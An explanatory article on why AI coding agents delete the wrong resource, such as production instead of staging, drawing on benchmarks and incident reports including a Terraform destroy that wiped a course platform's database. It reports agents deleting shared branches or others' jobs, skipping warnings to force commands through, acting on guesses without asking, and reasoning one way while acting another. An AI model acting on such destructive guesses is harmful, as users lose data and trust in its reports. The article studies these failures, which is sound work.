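# How AI agents mistake production for a test environment when asked to delete something

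## What makes a request to delete "the database" ambiguous?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands or calling tools. Programmers and companies let agents work on their files, servers and cloud accounts, and part of that work is cleanup, such as deleting test data, removing old files or starting again from a clean copy. Cleanup requires destructive actions, which delete or overwrite something and can't easily be undone. A user may ask an agent to reset "the database", empty "the bucket" or delete "old branches" when several resources fit those words, and the agent sometimes destroys one that the user wanted to keep. The damage is worst when real customers depend on that resource. The mistake is easy to make because almost everything behind an ordinary website exists in several copies.

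### The copies behind one website

A small shop that sells tea online might run its website as a program on a server, a computer that answers requests from other computers. The program keeps its records in a database, with separate tables for customers, products and orders. A short typed command can fetch a single order from a table, and a command of about the same length can delete the table. Product photographs and invoices are kept in a storage bucket, a named container for files that a cloud company rents out. The shop's developers keep the program's source code in a repository, which records each change. They work in branches, parallel versions of the code where they can try something without affecting the main version. A branch often exists under the same name on a developer's laptop and on a server that the team shares. To open any of these, a person or program presents a credential,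 which is a password, key or token that the system accepts as proof of permission.

An online shop runs more than one copy of its system so that developers can test unfinished changes, such as a new checkout page, without affecting customers. An environment is one complete copy of a system that serves one purpose. Production is the environment that real users and real data depend on, and staging is a copy for trying changes before they reach production. The rule in *I. Codebase*, part of The Twelve-Factor App's guidelines for building web services, is that one body of code has many running copies, typically a production site, one or more staging sites, and a copy on each developer's machine. A shop with three developers and one staging site runs five copies. If each copy has its own database, the phrase "the database" has five candidates, meaning resources that the words of a request could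 refer to.

Developers make these copies alike on purpose. The Twelve-Factor App's *X. Dev/prod parity* advises keeping the environments as similar as possible, down to the type and version of the database software, because small incompatibilities cause code that passed its tests in staging to fail in production. The advice is sound, but it also means that a command written for a developer's laptop runs equally well in production, where it might have failed if the two used different kinds of database.

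The copies still differ in a handful of settings, while the code stays the same. The Twelve-Factor App's *III. Config* lists these settings as the addresses of databases and other services, the credentials for outside services, and values such as the site's own web address. It also advises against grouping settings under environment names, because the names multiply as a project grows and developers add their own, such as "joes-staging". A team that follows this advice exactly has a setting that holds a database address, and perhaps nothing beside it that marks the address as production.

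To save money, the owner of a tea shop keeps two databases on one server, `shop` for production and `shop_staging` for testing. Both have the same tables and columns, but `shop` holds real customers and `shop_staging` holds invented ones. Dina, a developer, has spent the week testing a new checkout page and has left staging full of abandoned orders. Her agent has a credential that opens both databases. She types "reset the database", meaning that the agent should delete every table, recreate the tables and load the sample records.

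### What the word "the" takes for granted

Philosophers have argued for more than a century about phrases like "the database". Bertrand Russell held in *On Denoting* (1905) that "the", strictly used, involves uniqueness, so "the father of Charles II was executed" says, among other things, that Charles II had exactly one father. By that standard, "the database" picks out nothing in the tea shop, which has two. P. F. Strawson objected in 1950 with a case that Moldovan takes up again in *The Real Problem with Uniqueness*. Someone walks into an office and truthfully remarks that the table is covered with books, although the world is full of tables. For Strawson, the speaker presupposes only that one thing is both a table and under discussion. Russell's defenders reply that "the table" is short for something like "the table in front of me", which the speaker could supply on request. Either way,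 the listener has to add something that the words leave out. Clark and Marshall's *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* examines what entitles a speaker to count on that. In one of its cases, Ann and Bob read in the morning paper which film the Roxy is showing. Ann later sees a correction in the late edition and asks Bob whether he has ever seen "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight". Her phrase fits exactly one film, but Bob will most likely think of the one in the morning paper. Ann needs good reason to believe that Bob can work out which film she means, and that takes knowledge they both have and both know they share. People draw such knowledge from what they can see together, what one of them has already mentioned, and what everyone in their community knows. "The library" works between two people at Stanford University if each knows that the other belongs there too.

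A colleague at the next desk would probably carry out Dina's request correctly. The colleague can see the staging site open on her screen, complained with her about the abandoned orders at lunch, and knows that nobody on the team resets production on a Thursday afternoon. An agent starting a fresh session may know none of this. It has other clues, such as the database names and project files, but Dina didn't choose her words with those in mind. She was thinking only of the database she has been cluttering up all week.

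A contractor who has only worked on staging, and does not know that production is on the same server, would be even more confident that "the database" was specific enough.

The agent also cannot resolve the ambiguity by ruling production out. In the week before the shop opens, its production database contains only trial orders, and a request to reset "the database" might well mean that one. A month later, the same person could make the same request and want production left alone.

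*SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of the ways agents' work goes wrong, calls this "context ambiguity", meaning that the user's goal is clear but could apply to several things. It distinguishes this from an ambiguous goal, as when a music student tells a tutoring agent "this is too slow" and could mean the playback, the pace of the lessons or the timing of a passage. "Reset" is a little ambiguous in that way too, since some people would only want the tables emptied. But even if Dina explained exactly what she meant by "reset", the agent would still have to find out which database she meant.

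### From words to a name, and from a name to a target

Two steps come between Dina's request and any loss of data. First, the agent decides which named resource she means by "the database", such as `shop_staging`. Then the software that runs the agent's command turns that name, or the absence of a name, into a database at a specific address. The target is the resource that the command actually changes. Either step can go wrong while the other works.

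Suppose the agent lists the databases on the server and finds `shop` and `shop_staging`. The project's folder is named "shop" and the request doesn't mention staging, so the agent picks `shop`. The software follows the agent's command and deletes every table in that database, including the shop's real orders, because the agent chose the wrong database. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar mistake, adapted from the company's internal log of agents' misbehaviour. A user told an agent to "cancel my job", a job being a computing task on a shared group of machines. The agent looked through the jobs there and tried to delete the one with the most similar name. Anthropic points out that the user may have meant another job, and that the one the agent picked could have belonged to somebody else.

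Suppose instead that the agent reads Dina's notes on the checkout page and correctly concludes that she means staging. It runs the project's reset script, which the developers always use for staging. The script contains no database name and takes the address from a setting on Dina's machine. That morning Dina changed the setting to production's address to look up a customer's complaint and forgot to change it back, so the script empties `shop`. Settings like this make up the default context, which determines where a command goes when it names no environment. Even a command that explicitly names staging will reach production if somebody once pasted production's address into the settings beside the label "staging".

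Both accidents delete the same data, but they look different beforehand. When the agent picks `shop`, the wrong name appears in the command, so anyone who reads it before it runs could notice the mistake. When the setting is wrong, the command itself looks correct. The agent may even say that it is about to reset staging and ask Dina to confirm. She correctly says yes and still loses her customers' orders. Asking what the user meant can correct the agent's choice of resource, but it can't reveal where the command will go. To find that out, a person or program has to check the connection itself, for instance by querying the server to see which database is open and whether the customers in it are real.

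The errors can also cancel out. If an agent wrongly picks production but runs the script while the setting points to staging, Dina gets what she wanted, and the set-up appears to work despite its two faults.

Zhou and colleagues make a similar distinction in their catalogue, compiled from 55 studies. They separate failures of reasoning and planning, which happen before an agent acts, from failures of execution, which happen when it calls tools and other systems. They put context ambiguity under reasoning and planning. Their execution failures fit the tea shop less well. Many of the 36 types on the list leave an error message, such as an unavailable tool or a malformed response. The closest entry to Dina's accident is a click on the wrong button, and no entry has a name like "right command, wrong environment". That is perhaps understandable, since the software did not fail. A database server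 returns a success message whether it deleted the right tables or the wrong ones, so an agent that relies on that message has no reason to stop.

### What counts as a wrong-target error

An agent makes a wrong-target error when it changes a resource other than the one the user meant, regardless of its permissions or the size of the loss. Dina's agent made this error in both accidents even though it had a valid credential for `shop`. If Dina had wanted production cleared before opening day and the agent had emptied staging, that would also have been a wrong-target error, though a less harmful one.

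Two other faults lead to similar headlines. An agent can delete too much of the right resource, as when Dina asks it to remove last week's trial orders from staging and it removes every order there. Or it can delete something when nobody asked for a deletion, as when Dina asks why the checkout page is slow and the agent drops a table that looks unused.

Anthropic sorts its cases in a related way, into "honest mistakes" and "overeager behavior." An agent makes an honest mistake when it takes a shared resource for a test-only one, or somebody else's branch for its own. An agent is overeager when it understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by deleting something it judged to be in the way.

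Real cases do not always fit just one of these categories. In another of the company's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. If the user meant only the branches on their own machine, the agent made a wrong-target error. If the user meant the shared server but had only two or three dead branches in mind, the agent chose the right place but tried to delete too much. The command is the same either way, so only the user could say which they meant. Anthropic's post lists the deletion of remote branches "from a misinterpreted instruction" among the company's past incidents and in the next sentence attributes it to an overeager model, and both descriptions may be fair.

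## Which clues do agents use to choose among several candidates?

Dina's agent has to match "the database" to one particular name. It can see which folder it is working in, which servers respond, what each resource is called, what Dina has talked about so far, and often who created a resource and when somebody last used it. People use the same clues. Each clue is right often enough that an agent can complete many cleanups before one goes wrong.

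It is much easier to establish what an agent did than why. Logs keep the commands, so an investigator can see which lists the agent looked at and which name it put in the deletion command. Investigators usually have to infer the reason, because two or three clues often favour the same name. An agent's written reasoning helps, but it isn't proof. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, tested agents on an ordinary desktop computer and found that some wrote down one line of reasoning and then acted differently. Anthropic hasn't published its incident log, and the entries in its post are short adaptations that mostly describe the agent's actions.

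### The project folder and the server that responds

People usually start an agent in the folder of the project they want help with, so the agent can rule out the company's other projects. The folder contains the project's code, its settings and often notes on how to run it. The database in those settings is therefore a better guess than any other database the agent can reach.

The current folder is a misleading clue when the user switches to another project without switching folders. Suppose Dina has been working on the shop's website and, in the same session, asks the agent to "empty the photo bucket". She means the bucket for the newsletter, a separate project whose draft pictures she no longer needs. The agent looks in the website's settings, finds the bucket with the product photographs and empties that.

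Even when the folder identifies the right project, it may not show which copy of the website Dina means. All the copies run the same code, so she uses the same folder for both staging and production. If its settings list both databases, the folder narrows the choice to those two but can't help the agent choose between them.

Another clue is which addresses respond when the agent tries them. If a project lists three databases and two return errors while the third opens, it is natural to conclude that the third is in use and the others are leftovers. That is often correct, since dead addresses build up in projects over the years and a developer's laptop rarely runs more than one database for a project.

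Test copies are switched off more often than production. Teams shut staging down at night to save money, and a developer's own copy runs only while the laptop is on, but production has to run all the time. Suppose the tea shop has moved staging to its own server, which shuts down at six, and Dina asks for her reset at seven. Only production responds. The more reliably a company runs production, the more strongly this clue favours it over the test copies.

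The underlying problem is the agent's incomplete list of candidates. Zhou and colleagues illustrate context ambiguity with an agent that a user tells to "click this button" when there are several buttons on the screen. That agent can see every candidate, but an agent that works on databases or cloud storage has to search for them.

*You Know What I Mean* (Fuchs, Katz and Goldberg, 2026) measured how well agents identify the item that a vague phrase refers to. The researchers collected 400 chat excerpts between software developers, each containing a link to an item on GitHub, where developers store and discuss code. The item was an issue (a report of a problem or a proposal), a pull request (a proposed change to the code) or a commit (a recorded change). A language model replaced each link with a vaguer phrase, such as "I opened a ticket for this". The agents then had to find the item using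 at most ten calls to 22 tools that could search and read GitHub but not change anything. The researchers had discarded every conversation that fitted another item equally well, so each of the 400 had one right answer.

Gemini 3 Flash did best, finding the right item in 67.0% of cases. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached 63.25% with Opus 4.7, and five other capable models scored between 49% and 60.25%. Two weaker models almost always failed.

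For the seven stronger agents, 70% to 92% of failures happened because the right item had never appeared in anything the agent looked at. Once it had appeared, they chose it 81% to 91% of the time. They were fairly good at comparing candidates but much worse at finding them all. More searching helped Gemini 3 Flash, which rose from 23% with one tool call to 74% with sixteen on a subset of 280 conversations. Similarly, Dina's agent can't compare `shop` with `shop_staging` if it has never come across `shop_staging`.

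### Names and labels

People name things after their purpose, so the resource whose name most resembles the request is normally the right one. If Dina asks for the newsletter photos and there is a bucket called `newsletter-photos`, she would be annoyed if the agent hesitated.

In Anthropic's "cancel my job" case, the agent chose the job with the closest matching name. The user's request, as Anthropic reports it, didn't include a name to match, so the agent must have compared the job names with something else, perhaps a project or script from earlier in the session. Anthropic doesn't say what it was.

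The most useful word in the request was probably "my", because it limits the candidates to jobs that this user started. Similar names are poor evidence of who started a job, because colleagues on the same project tend to give their jobs nearly the same names. Names may not distinguish one person's jobs from each other either, since someone who runs the same job five times may change only the number at the end. Anthropic doesn't say whose job the agent picked, or whether the agent could see the owners.

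Shayegani and colleagues built a test in which agents couldn't rely on a script's name to choose the right one. The user asks the agent to run a script in the current folder that tidies up the files, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often guessed from the names and ran one without opening it, which deleted all the files. Scripts are text files, so the agents could have read both before running either.

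Similar candidates also caused trouble in the GitHub test. In one conversation, a developer wished that a game-programming project would split its mathematics code into a separate part, and a colleague replied that an issue already covered this. At least two issues did, and the later one explicitly restarted the discussion from the earlier one. On cases with a close competitor like this, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 fell from 63% overall to 44%, and GPT-5 mini fell from 49% to 38%. Of the seven stronger agents, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well on these cases as it did overall. All seven did better than their own average when the only difficulty was that the conversation shared few words with the item's title.

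A label such as "test", "old" or "tmp" in a resource's name records what somebody thought the resource was for when they created it. The label is usually still accurate, because a person who sets up a test database has good reason to mark it as one.

A resource's name tends to stay the same when its use changes, because programs find the resource by name and would stop working if somebody changed it. Suppose the tea shop's owner created its first bucket, `tea-test`, while trying out cloud storage. The shop then opened in a hurry, and every invoice since has gone into that bucket. If Dina asks an agent to delete the test buckets, it will include `tea-test`. The word "old" can also mislead, even when it is accurate. A table named `orders_old` may be the one the website used before a redesign, and also the only record of what customers bought in the shop's first two years.

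An agent can infer little from a name without an environment label. Production often has the plainest name because it came first, and `shop` needed no label before `shop_staging` existed.

Anthropic describes the honest mistake of taking a shared resource for a test-only one, but doesn't say why an agent would make it. A misleading label would explain the mistake, as would a reference to the resource in a test file, or the agent having only ever used the resource in tests.

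### The last thing anybody mentioned

In conversation, "it" or "the bucket" usually refers to something just mentioned. If Dina's last few messages were all about staging, she wants staging reset. But suppose she stops working on the checkout page to have the agent look up a customer's order in production. Once the agent finds the order, she types "ok, now reset the database". She is thinking about the checkout page again, but the last database mentioned was production, so an agent that relies on the most recent mention could reset the wrong one.

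Language models also favour the last item when its position means nothing. *It Depends* (Ellinger and Groh, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek v3, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 8B on short conversations that introduced three things in a sentence each, such as a helicopter, an owl and a drum. The user then asked a question like "Why can it fly?", which fits both the helicopter and the owl. The test included 227 of these conversations and another 52 in which only one thing fitted.

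To test the effect of order, Ellinger and Groh ran the English conversations with the three things in every possible sequence. A model with no preference would pick each position a third of the time. These models picked the last one in 39% to 47% of cases and the middle one in only 17% to 29%. GPT-4o mini slightly preferred the first to the last, and the other four preferred the last. The order carried no information, so this preference was a bias. It would make Dina's agent more likely to choose production just because production was mentioned last, in addition to any effect of what the agent had sensibly inferred from the conversation.

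A later mention of another candidate can also lead an agent to abandon a correct choice. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that receive video from a camera on the user's head and carry out errands on websites. In one task, the user asked about a blue-and-white shirt, then put it aside and picked up a red-and-black one, but the request still concerned the first shirt. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash received only the video and an alert that the scene had changed, it stayed with the blue-and-white shirt. When it also received an accurate written description of the new scene, which drew attention to the red-and-black shirt, it switched to that one.

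### "I created this" and "nobody uses this"

Agents create a lot of clutter, such as temporary files, trial databases and branches for trying out changes. Removing it afterwards is good practice, and a resource the agent created a few minutes ago is among the safest to delete.

How safe it is for an agent to delete something it believes it created depends on its evidence. The evidence is strong if the agent deletes `trial_db_3` and the session contains the command that created it. It is much weaker if the agent goes by appearances, such as a branch name in its usual style or a file in the place where it normally puts temporary files. If Dina and a colleague use the same kind of agent, the two agents will name their branches in much the same way, and either could mistake the other's unfinished work for its own leftovers. The recorded author may not help, because an agent on Dina's laptop commonly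 works under her name. The history then shows the same author for her branches and the agent's.

Anthropic doesn't say what leads an agent to mistake somebody else's branch for its own. Elsewhere in the post, the company describes a program that checks agents' commands, and gives a hypothetical example of an agent telling the program that "this target is definitely agent-owned". Anthropic's engineers evidently think an agent might say this without good grounds.

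Agents can overlook who owns something even when that information is visible. In one of the GitHub conversations, a developer referred to "the issue I opened", and Gemini 3 Flash chose an issue that somebody else had opened, although GitHub shows who opened each one. Fuchs and colleagues checked the six stronger models for this kind of mistake and found that it made up between 1% and 7% of their wrong answers.

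Disuse is the most natural clue in a cleanup, since the point is to remove what nobody needs. Most files that nobody has opened for three years will never be opened again. The exceptions are things kept for occasional or emergency use. Many companies keep a standby database, which receives a copy of every order but serves no customers until the main database breaks down, so it looks abandoned if judged by customer traffic. A backup bucket may go unopened for two years because nobody has needed a backup. If the tea shop's accountant runs a tax report every January from a table that nothing else uses, that table will have been idle for ten months by November, even though the accountant will need it again in January.

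It also matters whether the agent checks when a table was last read or when it was last changed. The shop's price list may not have changed since spring, even though the website reads it every time a customer opens a page. An agent that sorts tables by the date of the last change will rank the price list among those most likely to be unused.

### How many things "old branches" can mean

In the other case from Anthropic's log, the user asked for a cleanup of "old branches", so several of these clues applied at once. Because the request is plural, an agent also has to choose a set of branches and can get it partly right.

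Apart from the choice between the laptop and the shared server, "old" has at least three ordinary senses. It can mean that nobody has changed the branch for a long time. It can mean that the branch has served its purpose because the main version of the code already contains its changes, which developers describe as "merged". Or it can mean that the branch belongs to somebody who has moved on. The tea shop might have these five on its shared server:

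| Branch | Last change | In the main version already? | Author |
|---|---|---|---|
| `checkout-redesign` | yesterday | no | Dina |
| `gift-cards` | seven months ago | no | Dina |
| `fix-postage` | two weeks ago | yes | Dina |
| `summer-sale` | fourteen months ago | yes | Omar, who has left |
| `loyalty-points` | five months ago | no | Omar, who has left |

If "old" means unchanged for three months, the agent should delete `gift-cards`, `summer-sale` and `loyalty-points`. If it means merged, the agent should delete `fix-postage` and `summer-sale`. If it means left behind by a former colleague, the agent should delete `summer-sale` and `loyalty-points`. Only `summer-sale` is old in all three senses.

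Each sense can apply to the laptop, the server or both, which makes nine readings. If Dina might also want two or three conditions to hold together, such as merged and unchanged for three months, there are seven possible definitions of "old" and twenty-one readings. Different cutoffs for how many months count as old would add more.

The readings differ greatly in how much work they could destroy. Deleting merged branches loses no code, because the main version already has it. Deleting by age would remove `gift-cards`, which Dina has put aside until December, and `loyalty-points`, which Omar never finished. Where the branch is deleted matters just as much. If a developer deletes a branch from a laptop, the copy on the server remains, but if an agent deletes it from the server, it disappears from the place where everyone looks for it, and restoring it depends on a colleague who still has a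 copy or on a recovery feature of the hosting service.

Anthropic doesn't give the pattern the agent used to pick branches from the server's list. Patterns match text, so if the list contained only names, the agent chose branches by name, which fits none of the three senses above. If the list also contained dates or authors, the agent could have used those.

Anthropic also does not explain why the agent went to the shared server. It may have expected old branches to pile up there, or it may have used a command that lists remote branches along with local ones and then treated them all alike. The user did not say where to look or what counted as "old", so the agent decided both. Whether it should have asked first depends on how much a question would interrupt the user and how much harm a mistake could do.

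### How readily a model settles on one reading

When the clues leave two possible candidates, an agent can look for more information, ask the user, or pick one. Most evidence about what agents do in this situation comes from tests in which the choice was harmless.

Ellinger and Groh sorted the models' replies by whether they asked which thing the user meant, hedged ("if you mean the owl...") or simply answered. Across the five models and five languages, the models simply answered in 78% of the cases where two things still fitted. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B were more cautious, especially in English, where GPT-4o simply answered in only 30% of cases. Both hedged more often than they asked. Averaged over the languages, GPT-4o hedged in 35% of its replies and asked in about 5%, and Qwen3-32B hedged in 41% and asked in 8%. When the user also requested simple language, the share of cases where the models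 simply answered rose to 97% across all five models.

Ellinger and Groh accepted a plain answer as correct if it covered both candidates that fitted. That is reasonable for a question about owls and helicopters, where covering both adds one sentence, but in a cleanup, covering every candidate means deleting them all. Hedging doesn't work well there either, since a remark like "assuming you mean staging" protects nobody if the agent runs the command before the user can reply.

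When GPT-4o was told to think the ambiguity through first and to ask if the question was still unclear, its share of acceptable replies in English fell from 81% to 44%. In roughly half the cases, it settled on one of the two candidates and ignored the other. Extra training worked far better. After training on 1,388 pairs of good and bad replies, the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, went from 13% acceptable replies to 96%. But it also asked and hedged more in conversations where only one candidate fitted, so some of the improvement came from a general shift towards caution.

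Those models are now old, and they only had to reply in words. Chen and colleagues tested 2026 models as agents that act on simulated copies of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps. In 28 of the tasks, the user's words fitted more than one object in view. The instructions allowed the agents to ask the user, and the answer would have settled which object was meant. Six models each attempted the 28 tasks while the video was still arriving, and they asked the user in three of the 168 runs.

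Four of the models, GPT-6.1 Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, still chose the right item in 78 of their 112 attempts. Chen and colleagues checked what the agent had known when it made each of these 78 choices. In 69 of them, at least two readings were still possible and called for different choices. In three the user's reply had settled the question, in three the evidence had settled it or one item suited every reading, and the last three were unclear.

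One user wanted the sweets right next to a blue bag of Airheads, which had a bag of Trolli on its left and a bag of Russell Stover on its right. Terra asked which bag the user meant, learned that it was the left one, and bought the Trolli. The three other agents bought the Trolli without asking. All four passed, and nobody could tell from the baskets which agent had known what the user wanted. In another task, the user wanted a spare of a kitchen tool but didn't make clear which one. DeepSeek bought a cutting board without asking. Gemini asked and found out that the user meant the scale behind the board.

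The same thing can happen with deletions. If Dina's agent correctly guesses that she means staging, she sees a clean staging database and has no reason to suspect that it guessed. After ten such successes, she may well stop reading the commands.

The models did sometimes ask questions. In a longer set of tasks, which mixed ambiguous requests with changes of plan, Gemini obtained a clarifying answer on 26 of 68 occasions and DeepSeek on 9. Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it suggests that how often a model asks on one kind of task is a poor guide to how often it will ask on another.

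Agents showed a related habit in the GitHub test, although the right answer could be found in every case. The six stronger models that Fuchs and colleagues analysed for this named a real but wrong item in 26% to 42% of their runs. Between 28% and 45% of the wrong answers contradicted something plain in the conversation, such as a date, an author, or whether the item was still open, so a simple check would have exposed them. In one case a developer wrote about a pull request that was still waiting for feedback, and Gemini 3 Flash chose one that the project had already accepted. The set-up encouraged guessing to some extent, since the agents could not ask the developers questions.

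A mistake in any of these three tests does no harm, since the agent only names the wrong web page, puts the wrong sweets in an imaginary basket or explains the flight of the wrong object. The results show how readily models settle on one interpretation, but not how often agents destroy the wrong resource. An agent might be more careful about deleting a database than about buying sweets, and none of the tests compared the two.

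Shayegani and colleagues came closer to real damage by giving agents control of a complete simulated computer, where they could run programs, send messages and delete files. Of the 90 tasks, 30 were ambiguous or left out something important, including the one with the two scripts. The researchers tested nine models, among them GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4. Another language model judged whether each agent showed an intention that would lead to a bad outcome, and whether it acted on that intention.

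On average, the agents showed bad intentions in 74.0% of the 30 ambiguous tasks and carried them out in 42.6%. Claude Opus 4 showed them least often, in 57% of the tasks, but it was capable enough to carry them out in 47%. The small model Llama 3.2 11B showed bad intentions in 77% of the tasks but carried them out in only 17%, mostly because it couldn't operate the computer well enough.

These figures don't show how often agents fail in ordinary work. The researchers refined the tasks in pilot runs until the tasks reliably brought out the behaviour, so they are harder to get right than a typical request. The judge and human reviewers agreed about 94% of the time, but that comparison used 48 runs by a single model, GPT-4.1. The 30 tasks also cover several kinds of assumption, and only some of the failures involved picking the wrong one of several existing resources, as with the two scripts.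 In other cases, agents invented an email address or a payment amount, or overlooked a permission setting.

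## How can a command meant for a test copy reach production?

An agent can work out which database Dina means and still delete the other one, because her reset script takes the database address from the default context. Developers leave addresses out of such scripts on purpose, so that one script works for every copy of the system. The command doesn't show the settings that supply the address, which may come from a file in the project folder, a default somebody chose last week, the terminal window where the agent started, or a tool's record of its earlier work.

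### An address in a settings file

The tea shop's program looks up its database address under a name such as `DATABASE_URL`. On a developer's laptop, the value usually comes from `.env`, a small text file in the project's folder. The web project plyr has an example in its notes on *database migrations*. A migration is a recorded change to a database's structure, such as a new column, that developers can repeat on every copy. When a plyr developer runs `uv run alembic upgrade` on a laptop, it changes the development database, but the same command on the production server changes the production database because `DATABASE_URL` has a different value there.

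The plyr developers consider this safe because the address on the laptop leads to the development database, so nobody can migrate production from there by accident. That protection fails if someone puts the production address in the laptop's file, as people sometimes do. Dina did it to look up a complaint. The address then stays in the file until someone removes it, and it looks much like any other. The company that hosts plyr's databases identifies the development one as `muddy-flower-98795112` and the production one as `cold-butterfly-11920742`. An agent that finds one of those names in an address can't tell which database it leads to unless it already knows which name is which.

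Copying a project can also copy its database address. Replit, whose website lets people build and run apps with an agent's help, has told customers that some older apps still use a database created for a different app. Those apps began as copies, and each copy could keep the original's connection. If the owner of such a copy asks an agent to clear out "the database", the agent may empty a database that belongs to someone else.

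A Claude Code user lost 87 tables because of a settings file, according to *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026). Will Madden works for Prisma, which makes a widely used tool for changing the structure of databases. His account is a couple of sentences long and links to the user's report on GitHub. The user had asked for a change to a single field, but the `.env` file contained the production address, and the tool had no check that would have caught it.

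To explain how one field became 87 tables, Madden starts with commands that developers use on their own machines. `prisma db push`, for example, changes a database to match the description in the project's code. It deletes any data that no longer fits, but stops with a warning first. When an agent runs the command and nobody is at the keyboard to answer, the error message includes the option that skips the warning. Madden thinks agents use it because they are trying to make the command succeed. Skipping the warning is reasonable on a development database full of invented customers.

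Madden doesn't say which command this agent ran. A push should remove only what the project's description lacks, so the loss of 87 tables suggests either a complete reset or a description that was badly out of date. His article also promotes a new version of Prisma that has no reset command, which gives him a reason to blame the old tools more than the agent. But he admits that older versions of his company's product suggested wiping the database whenever they couldn't handle its state.

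### A choice that stays in force

Some tools keep sending commands to the last target the user selected. Many companies run their programs on a cluster, a group of machines that software manages as one, and developers often control clusters with a program called `kubectl`. Once Dina selects a cluster by name, `kubectl` sends all her later commands there until she selects another. It saves her choice in a file in her home folder, so it survives a restart and normally applies in every window she opens. Google's command-line program for its cloud saves a selected project in much the same way.

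Suppose the tea shop has grown to need two clusters. At nine in the morning, Dina selects the production cluster to find out why a payment failed, then closes the window. At three, she asks her agent to clear the finished test jobs from staging. The agent runs `kubectl delete jobs --all`, as most guides would suggest, but production is still selected, so the command deletes production's jobs.

The agent could have read every file in the project's folder without finding the cause, because the cluster selection is saved under Dina's account on the laptop, not in the project's files. A short command prints the name of the selected cluster, and the agent would probably have noticed the mistake if it had run that command first. But if Dina switches clusters in her own window after that check, while the agent is working in another, the agent's next command goes to the new cluster.

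### When two settings disagree

Programs often accept the same setting from several places, so they need a rule for which value to use. Commonly, a value in the command itself overrides one set in the terminal (the window where people type commands), and the terminal's value overrides one in a file. This is convenient for one-off exceptions, such as when Dina wants to use a different database for ten minutes without editing a file that the whole project relies on.

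An agent can check a project's settings file, see the staging address, and still reset the production database. Suppose Dina sets `DATABASE_URL` to the production address in her terminal, looks up a customer's order, and then starts her agent in the same window. The agent and any script it runs inherit that setting. The agent opens `.env`, finds the staging address, tells Dina that the project is set to staging, and runs the reset script. Like many JavaScript projects, Dina's reads `.env` with an add-on called dotenv, which by default keeps any value the terminal has already set. The script therefore ignores the staging address in `.env` and connects to production.

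Tools have different rules for which setting takes precedence, and some use the value in the file. Others read several files, such as `.env` and `.env.local`, and rank those too. An agent may apply one tool's rule to another tool that works differently.

Automated tests make this mix-up especially destructive because many of them empty their database first so that every run starts from the same point. yurukusa, who distributes an add-on that blocks such commands in Claude Code, cites a report that Claude loaded a `.env` file with a production address and then ran tests that wiped the production database. The one-line summary doesn't explain why the tests used that address. The loaded value may have overridden the tests' own settings, or the tests may have had no settings of their own. The plyr developers' *database migrations* notes describe a setup that guards against the second possibility,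 in which tests use a separate database on the developer's own machine and the test code supplies its address.

### A list that decides what "everything" means

Terraform is a program that creates servers, databases and networks in a cloud account from a written description. It keeps a list of what it has created, called the state file, and uses it to match each item in the description to a real resource. `terraform plan` prints the changes needed to make the real resources match the description, `terraform apply` makes those changes, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything on the list.

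`terraform destroy` needs no names or addresses. It removes whatever the state file in the folder lists, whether that is three trial servers or a whole company's systems. If the file is empty or missing, Terraform has no record of what exists and plans to build everything again.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev describes running into both problems on the evening of 26 February 2026. Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning, and he knows Terraform well enough to teach it. He was moving the website of a new project, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon's cloud. He decided to add it to the Terraform project that already ran the DataTalks.Club course platform, because sharing a private network would save him perhaps five to ten dollars a month. Claude Code, which was doing the work, advised him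 to keep the two separate, but he overruled it.

Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so when the agent ran `terraform plan`, Terraform proposed to create the entire course platform from scratch. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalled a plan with about a hundred resources where he had expected five or six. He had switched off Claude Code's permission prompts, so the agent was already applying the plan while he was still wondering about the number. By the time he stopped it, his account contained some duplicate resources.

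He told the agent to use Amazon's command-line program to work out which resources were new and delete only those. He told Rootly that he also warned it not to touch production and asked to see the list first. This was a careful approach because the agent had to pick out each resource, so a production resource would be listed only if the agent misidentified it.

While the agent worked, Grigorev archived the Terraform folder on his old computer, including production's state file, and copied the archive to his new computer. Thinking that the cleanup had finished, he told the agent about the archive so that it could compare the old resources with the new ones. The agent unpacked the archive into its working folder, and Grigorev didn't notice that production's state file had replaced the one that listed the duplicates.

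The agent then ran into trouble with the remaining deletions and proposed `terraform destroy`, because Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev found this logical and let it go ahead. The command would have made sense earlier in the evening, when the state file in the folder recorded what the interrupted `apply` had built. The old state file had since replaced it, so the command deleted the course platform's database, network, load balancers and the cluster that ran the site. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Its automatic backups disappeared with it.

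Around midnight Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill. Amazon's staff found a backup he couldn't see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows.

Both accounts come from Grigorev, who blames himself in each, and they differ only on small points. In his article, the agent gives up on deleting items one by one because it cannot finish, while in the interview it proposes a shortcut because individual deletions are "boring". Neither account makes clear whether the agent realised that it had changed what `destroy` would delete. Grigorev told Rootly that he would never have unpacked production's state file into the working folder and then run `destroy`, because he knows what the command does. The agent had probably read plenty about Terraform's state file too, so it more likely failed to connect its two actions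 than lacked general knowledge.

Grigorev had one state file for both the development and production versions of the course platform, because he worked alone and saw no need for two. Once that file was in the folder, `terraform destroy` would have deleted production even if the agent had been trying to clear only the development version.

### Production's address in a slot for scratch data

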